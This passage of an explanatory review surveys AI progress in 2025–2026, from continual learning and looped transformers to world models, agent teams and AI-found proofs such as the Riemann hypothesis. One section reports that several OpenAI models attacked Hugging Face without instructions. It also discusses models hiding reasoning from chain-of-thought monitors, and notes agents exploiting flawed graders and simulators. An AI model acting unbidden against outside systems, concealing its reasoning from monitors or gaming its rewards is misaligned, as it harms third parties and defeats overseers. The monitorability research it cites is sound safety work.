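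Nested Learning, published in November 2025 by the same team, extends the idea to many speeds. Its model, Hope, replaces the fixed blocks of a transformer with a chain of blocks, some of which update after every short stretch of text and others only after long ones. The fast blocks can therefore take in new information without disturbing the slow ones. In one test, a version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in its input. With the ordinary approach, the model lost the first language when it moved on to the second. With three speeds of block, it did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

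Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that this was no breakthrough and that Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still prepare the data for these models, and the published tests didn't show Hope acquiring a new skill in real work. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that the method was enough by itself. The largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion parameters, so it would have to be several hundred times larger to match the size of a frontier model. Its advantage could change a lot as it grows, as the gap between transformers and LSTMs did.

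### Training on experience

Other researchers keep the standard transformer and ask what it should train on, and which parameters should change.

In 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage, writes out facts that follow from it, trains on them, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of writing that lead to better answers. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on SEAL's writing, slightly more than after training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But when the model trained on many passages one after another, it began to forget the earlier ones.

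Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues at Meta tried to reduce forgetting with sparse memory finetuning. Their model has a layer with a very large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. Training on new text updates only the slots that the model uses much more for that text than for ordinary text. They taught the model a set of new facts and then tested it on older ones. Ordinary training cut its score on the old questions by 89%, and LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, cut it by 71%. Sparse updates cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The method suits facts better than skills, since a fact about one supplier may be stored in a few slots but a better way of judging roof damage probably isn't.

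To teach models new skills after release, developers have turned to reinforcement learning on real use. Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, has updated its Composer model from customers' sessions as often as every five hours. The method needs a reliable sign that a session went well, which most work lacks. All customers also get the same update, so the model learns what programmers in general want rather than how a particular firm works.

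*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared text and training as ways for a model to keep learning. A 9-billion-parameter model worked on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software project or querying one database. It tried each task 16 times and was scored before it could learn from that task, so any gain could come only from earlier tasks.

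| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Its past attempts, in the input | 49.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on those attempts | 51.6% |

Nearly all of the gain came from text, but training changed how the model used it. When the model could see past attempts, it looked up less and finished sooner, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its answer. Reinforcement learning restored some of the checking. No setting had more than 44 tasks, so the experiment can't show whether text would keep its lead over a year of work, when far more experience would have to fit in the same space.

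### Why companies freeze their models

Even a method that worked perfectly would be awkward to sell. A server handles many users at once by running all their requests through the same parameters. If each customer's model had learned different things, the server would have to load and run them separately. Small add-ons like LoRA's reduce the cost, and a large firm might pay for a model that had learned its business well, since a single senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year. A separate model makes much less sense for an ordinary chat user.

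Safety is another reason. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be abusive. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification. Benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of parameters, so they don't cover the updated model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

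### Did anyone solve it in 2026?

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would probably be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei was a little more cautious in 2026, when he saw a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two. Others had expected it to take longer. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person. In *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, five of the seven researchers who estimated the chance of widespread continual learners within three years put it below 50%.

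Douglas gave no test for "satisfying". If it means a model whose skill grows with experience as an employee's does, the work published by December 2026 doesn't show one. The largest attempt to measure this is *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026). More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five work assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to get the next, and later assignments build on earlier ones. All 17 systems tested had frozen parameters and saved their experience in notes and other files. The best, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

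Those figures look worse than they are because an agent that fails the first assignment forfeits the other four. A system that passed three quarters of the assignments it reached, with no improvement along the way, would pass 46% of the total and finish 24% of the series, which is almost exactly the observed result. The later assignments may be harder, in which case a steady pass rate could reflect some learning, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone. The normalised gain that Asawa and colleagues use is better evidence about learning, and the best system they tested achieved only a quarter of the possible gain. They tested models from the first half of the year, and newer ones may do better.

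Douglas and Mowshowitz have a much stronger case if they mean only that text lets models learn well enough to be useful. Raising a small model's success rate from 29% to 49% using only its own past attempts is a large gain. *When Memories Get Good* predicted this kind of steady improvement for 2026 and 2027, as models get better at writing notes and finding things in long inputs. But Epoch AI found in November that no model met its standard for an employee, which makes it hard to defend calling the problem "solved". Investors don't seem to consider it solved either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the start-up Noeri has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after deployment.

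### Learning from few examples

A model can keep learning without having high sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example, and the reverse is also possible. Cursor's model learns continually, but from a great many sessions. A model given three examples in its input may learn a new notation immediately but lose it an hour later.

Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers their most fundamental weakness. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone setting up a verifiable reward, because the teenager can tell right away when the driving is going badly. Sutskever accepts that evolution did most of the training for driving, by giving people excellent vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for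 evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people may simply have a better learning method.

Sutskever thinks continual learning also changes what developers should aim for. No one starts out able to do every job, and he similarly imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would be part of such a system's training.

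Robotics makes the gap easy to see. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a later essay by Dwarkesh Patel, points out that people can learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little practice. The hardware is therefore good enough, but the robots still lack software that can learn to pick up a dish without recordings from a thousand homes.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June essay, argued that these differences were matters of degree. People at work notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he said they were improving at both. Greenblatt also estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training run used about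 as much computation as 3,000 lifetimes, so a model that used both data and computation as efficiently as people do would very quickly surpass them.

Developers can make up for slow learning by running thousands of copies of a model at once and pooling what they learn, which no group of people can do nearly as well. Patel thinks this alone could amount to superintelligence once models learn on the job. Pooling works best for jobs that many firms have in common. No other firm has the insurer's rules about roof tiles, so the system can learn them only from the few dozen claims that one office handles in a month.

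## 2025 and 2026: hidden reasoning, world models and teams of agents

Besides continual learning, the next large gain could come from models that reason in numbers instead of words, predict what their actions will do before taking them, or divide a task among many copies of themselves.

### The bandwidth argument

A reasoning model makes one pass through its layers, writes a token, and reads that token back before the next pass. In *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, Linch (2026) compares a single pass to a snap answer and the written reasoning to a journal. Later passes can use numbers the network computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a token.

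A token carries little information. Choosing one from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. The list of numbers behind the choice, which researchers call the hidden state, might have 5,000 entries of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. A network can't use every bit, so the real loss is much smaller than this ratio of nearly 5,000 implies. Choosing a token also commits the model to one continuation, when a hidden state could keep several open.

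Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, feeds the hidden state directly back into the model as the next input, instead of a token (*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, 2026). Hao and colleagues started with a small model, GPT-2, that had learned to write out solutions. They replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on. In the results below, each hidden state counts as a token.

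| Test | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% with 25 tokens | 34.1% with 8 tokens |
| Logic puzzles that need search (ProsQA) | 77.5% with 49 tokens | 97.0% with 14 tokens |

The puzzles require finding a path through statements such as "every lempus is a rompus", and an early mistake leads to a dead end. Keeping several paths open should help with these puzzles but do little for a sum whose steps are obvious. However, Yuyi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that Coconut's hidden states act mostly as placeholders and that the model exploits shortcuts in the test data, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026).

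Hidden reasoning is also harder to train. A transformer can learn from every position of a written text at once, but it has to compute hidden states one after another. Reinforcement learning has also done little for hidden reasoning so far, according to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026). One likely reason is that methods like DeepSeek's need attempts that differ from one another, and Coconut always produces the same hidden states from the same input. A newer method, NF-CoT, adds a probability distribution over hidden states so that the model can sample them. Another, LSRL, translates each intermediate state into text and has a second model grade it. That raised scores by 4.27% on GSM8K and 2.06% on another mathematics test, but required many calls to the grader.

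### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token through a block of layers several times before choosing the next token, with the same parameters on every pass. This makes the model deeper without needing more memory for parameters.

Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, is the best published evidence that this works for language. Zhu and colleagues reported in October 2025 that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. The loops made Ouro better at combining the facts it had but didn't let it store more of them, as one would expect from extra computation with no extra parameters.

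Looping saves memory but doesn't save computation. If the looped block makes up 60% of a model and runs three times, each token takes 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.2 times as much computation as it would if the block ran once. To use less computation overall, the model then has to reach its answer in fewer than about 45% as many tokens.

More loops can also make results worse. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later passes overwrite correct deductions and undo finished solutions. To prevent this, its InfiLoop method keeps a running summary of earlier passes and learns how much of each update to accept. With only 7 million parameters, InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. It scored only 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle has a new rule,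 so looping seems to suit problems that have fixed rules and take many steps to solve.

### What is in the 2026 products

Two developers have said publicly that they sell looped models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model small enough for a laptop that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The model resolved 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming test, more than any other downloadable model with under 100 billion parameters. That score also reflects the model's data and training, so it doesn't show how much the loop contributed.

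Three days later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, which runs a block of its layers twice. Z.ai said that the model, with 750 billion parameters, performed like one with 2 to 3 trillion, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4. Z.ai also acknowledged that looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind.

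Much less is certain about GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique which improved the model would also make less of its thinking visible. Its anonymous source called the technique recurrent depth, another term for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. GPT-4 could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep still has to write down much of its reasoning. That rules out the more alarming versions of the story, though it doesn't show how much of Astra's improvement came from looping.

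### Losing the written record

An accidental benefit of written reasoning is that people, or weaker models they trust, can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one. It mattered in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), for *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Several experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

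Sebastian Raschka thinks critics were wrong to blame looping. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), translated into Chinese as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he argues that a stronger model writes out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but Raschka saw no evidence that looping was responsible.

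Later research partly supports Raschka. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. This ability improved when pretraining lowered prediction loss, and with some changes to architecture. Separately, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can each make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong link between pretraining loss and unwritten reasoning, and adds that looping can strengthen the effect.

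So some reasoning is becoming hidden whether or not developers use loops. The published gains from looping are mostly in efficiency, with a smaller model matching one several times its size. The largest jump in capability since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and researchers have yet to show that hidden reasoning can benefit as much.

### Predicting what happens next

A world model takes the state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the state that follows. An agent with one can predict the results of several actions before carrying out only the best.

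Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models alone won't reach human level because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the comparison shows only that vision, like text, is a large source of experience.

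Predicting video directly is wasteful, in LeCun's view, because a model would have to guess every leaf on every tree. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. A second, the predictor, uses this to guess the list that the encoder would produce for the hidden part:

loss = distance between predictor(encoder(visible part)) and encoder(hidden part)

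The encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable, such as the exact position of the leaves. But it could also reach zero loss without learning anything about the videos, by producing the same list for every one. Meta's V-JEPA models prevent this by computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training never adjusts directly.

Meta tested the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Its researchers trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal and encodes it. It samples many possible sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples again around them. The arm makes the first movement, and then the system plans again.

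In two laboratories absent from the training recordings, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Planning took 16 seconds per movement, compared with four minutes for a system that had to generate video. However, the tasks were short and there were few trials. The researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, and the results depended on the camera's position.

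### Practising inside a generated world

Google DeepMind has worked on world models that generate images. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user or an AI agent can move around in, at 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, and the model's memory of what it has shown lasts about a minute. DeepMind wants to use such worlds to train agents, which could practise there for years without causing real damage.

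Dreamer 4, which DeepMind researchers described in September 2025, is a more direct test of that plan. It learned how the game Minecraft works from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside its own simulation of the game. When the researchers put it into the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. It is far from reliable at finding diamonds, but succeeding at all is an achievement, because the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions and Dreamer 4 had never practised in the real game.

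Errors accumulate in a generated world, as they do over a long task. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because an agent will find and exploit the errors, much as language models exploit faulty graders. A generated world is also simpler than the real one, which is Sutton and Javed's complaint about simulators.

LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion in early 2026 for AMI Labs, a company set up to build world models. Meanwhile, language models kept improving at ARC-AGI-3, a test that might seem to require a world model. It puts a system into small games without instructions, so the system has to work out how each game responds to its actions. Raschka gives scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Scores depend on the software around the model, and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard set-up. A general language model with tools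 can evidently still learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment, at least in a simple grid. LeCun's argument remains strong for much harder environments, such as a cluttered kitchen.

### What Hassabis thought was missing

World models are one of Demis Hassabis's oldest interests, but he also sees other gaps in AI systems. In a January 2025 interview, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He also wanted consistency, because systems that were very strong in some areas were "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others. He wanted systems to invent their own hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and asked whether a program that could play Go at world-champion level could also invent the game.

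Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller steps. To make a sandwich, someone has to get bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which may mean stepping over something on the floor. A good planner leaves details like that last step until they come up.

Progress on the list has been uneven. Reasoning improved enormously within two years. Agents that finish week-long software tasks must be doing some hierarchical planning, though mostly where they can test each part. Long-term memory still consists largely of notes, and abilities still vary widely between tasks. Invention is the hardest to judge because there is no agreed test for it, and Hassabis's standard of rediscovering general relativity is deliberately extreme.

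### Dividing the work

A team of agents is easier to build than a world model because it needs no new kind of network. A lead agent splits a task into parts and gives each to another copy of the model, which works with its own input and returns a short report. The lead then merges the reports, and further copies may check them. Dividing the task this way differs from making many attempts at the whole task and keeping the best.

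In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool of this kind. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 models as assistants, did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 on the company's internal test of research questions. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, which can be divided up by company. But the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens.

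Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to remove that advantage in December 2025 by giving teams and single agents the same token budgets. They compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways to organise a team. On financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and market data separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step changes what the next one needs, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also gained little once a single agent could do about 45% of a task, because coordination used up tokens that would have gone into the work.

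Checking results also matters. In the same experiments, agents that worked separately with nobody comparing their results amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents with a coordinator.

### Why some tasks don't divide

Computer engineers have a formula for the limit, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence and *n* is the number of workers. If a tenth of a task is sequential, 100 agents finish it about 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents only 9.9 times as fast. The formula is optimistic, since it ignores the effort of coordinating. A hundred agents that all need to talk to one another form 4,950 pairs.

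Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran into this limit in February 2026, when 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. At first each copy could pick a different failing test and fix it. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one huge test. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini divided the task himself by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler only a random selection, which gave each copy different bugs to find. The finished program had 100,000 lines, could build Linux, and cost about $20,000 in tokens.

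Cursor went further in January 2026, running hundreds of agents at once on a single project. Its first design gave all agents the same role and used locks to stop two of them from changing the same file. Agents held the locks for too long, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Without locks, they made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts. Cursor then gave them different jobs. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers focused only on completing those tasks, and a judge decided after each round whether to continue.

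With this arrangement, Cursor's agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Programmers who downloaded the code soon complained that it didn't compile and relied on existing libraries for parts of the work. The agents could produce code much faster than anyone could read it. A large team of agents helps most when a quick, reliable check can catch mistakes, which is also when reinforcement learning works best.

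## 2026: results at and above expert level

Results can be checked more reliably in mathematics than in any other field, because a program can verify every step of a proof. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Models released the same year still failed more than half the tasks on some tests of office work.

### The year's models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking. In June, the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and both companies released stronger versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

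OpenAI explained Astra's gains only in outline. On the launch page, it credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest so far, using more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervision.

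Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above both Astra's 169 and the trend for earlier reasoning models. AI systems now contribute to the research behind new models, which could explain a faster rise in scores, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that this score is a single data point.

Rankings also depend on the index. Epoch AI gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Anthropic's model. On another pooled index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 leads 65.7 to 61.2, according to the table OpenAI published at Astra's launch.

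### Tests that models have nearly exhausted

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later an OpenAI model scored 100%, but only with software adapted to OpenAI's models rather than ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's model. The adapted software keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so the model presumably doesn't have to work out a game's rules again every few moves.

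| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in March | under 1% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from the AGI Society, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports the Fable 5.2 score. The standard column is better for comparing developers, and the adapted column is closer to what OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI's launch table mixes the two set-ups. It lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, but a footnote describes changed settings only for Astra. On the standard set-up, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol's 7.8%. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is an AGI.

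Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where a program can check the answers, compared with 87.8% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for Sol. Most of the published scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test had 41 problems, Astra missed one.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would typically each take a world expert up to a day. Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were initially counted as wrong, but the researchers then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. A test with an answer key can't measure much beyond the ability of the people who wrote the key, so evidence of greater ability has to come from problems that nobody has solved.

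### The Riemann hypothesis

AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in a short time. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start to May, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

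Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself doesn't converge. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ primes below 10³⁰. If the hypothesis holds, the standard estimate of that number is off by less than 3 × 10¹⁵, or about one part in five trillion.

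Claude had failed to solve the problem when it worked with less guidance. In August, Anthropic reported that the model couldn't settle the hypothesis but had found a new related result. Alpöge's timeline for the successful attempt runs from 6 October, when OpenAI made an announcement about a related method, to 16 November.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. The proof builds on an argument by Stepanov, which works in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses a function with many repeated zeros, but repeated zeros are defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding real one. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a long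 chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain would have √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it, unlike other recent AI results. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

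Alpöge released no conventional paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
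2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

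Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof uses no extra assumptions.

People can verify the proof far better than they understand it. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Within days, Luke Sernau and collaborators had shortened the code to about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat. Rubinstein has used AI models to draft a guide in ordinary mathematical language. Its second version had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

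Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help to prove the hypothesis around 2050, and a week before the announcement the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People contributed much less to the second result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Better methods had lowered the base of the exponential, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed for the hardest cases would always grow exponentially, doubling each time some fixed number of variables was added.

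Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in its algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*, so the larger the problem, the more variables must be added, on average, to double the running time. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than determining whether any exist. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Claude's result also has a Lean version. The site that hosts the paper requires contributors to disclose how much of it they understand, and Anthropic's entry reads "some parts".

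OpenAI had independently reached a similar result. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider finds that even the better of the algorithm's two versions tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm won't speed up any computation that anyone will ever run. The result still matters to theorists, who can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. Szeider also read the Lean statement that OpenAI had verified and found it a correct version of the result, with a slightly weaker bound.

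### Why a certain check takes models past people

A model that learns from human examples or ratings becomes hard to improve once it is better than the people who supply them, because they can no longer tell its good work from its bad. A proof checker avoids this problem because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, which it can do even for a proof that nobody understands. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep rewarding correct proofs at any level of difficulty, as long as the model sometimes finds one.

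Failed attempts are also cheap when a checker can reject them. At OpenAI's price for Astra's output, $50 per million tokens, the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's algorithm would cost $700. A thousand attempts of that length would cost $700,000, which is little for a famous theorem, even if only one succeeded. Without a checker, experts would have to read a thousand long manuscripts to find the correct one.

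Automatic checking also helps with proofs as long as the Riemann proof. If a model made a mistake in only one line out of a million, a proof with 17 million lines would contain about 17 mistakes on average, and the chance that it contained none would be about one in 24 million. A checker reports each mistake as it happens, so the model can fix it and continue. Proofs written in prose don't have this protection. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. One mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, other readers had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres 2026, *No. 035*).

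Models also draw on more mathematics than any one person knows. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that Alpöge's argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. People produced that theory, and Fields medallist Tim Gowers similarly said that OpenAI's result in May relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

A checker certifies only the formal statement, however, and someone still has to make sure that statement means what people think it means. The mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof, so checking one gives no assurance about the other. In November, Anthropic published a proof about the difficulty of algebraic problems and conceded that the match between its Lean statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". The Riemann hypothesis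 was an easier case because people had agreed on the formal statement before there was any proof.

### Work without an answer key

OpenAI's launch table also lists tests of professional and scientific work, and on several of these Astra barely improved on Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 78.5% | 100% |
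| AutomationBench (automating work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A program can check whether an attack works, but another language model has to grade the answers on HealthBench Professional. The pattern fits the idea that models improve fastest where success is easy to check.

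This pattern has exceptions in both directions. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, probably in part because of the targeted training that OpenAI mentions. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Astra gained only 1.4 points over Sol. Progress on a kind of work evidently depends on whether developers train for it, as well as on how easily they can check it.

Physics offers a closer comparison because the same model, Astra, did both work that a program can check and work that it can't. Astra got nearly all of the TheoPhysEval calculations right, and each had a definite answer. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, also used about 400 million of Astra's tokens to develop a quantum theory of gravity, which he published in November as an 83-page paper. Other physicists dispute the theory, and no program can settle the argument, whereas the Riemann proof took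 a day to verify despite being vastly longer.

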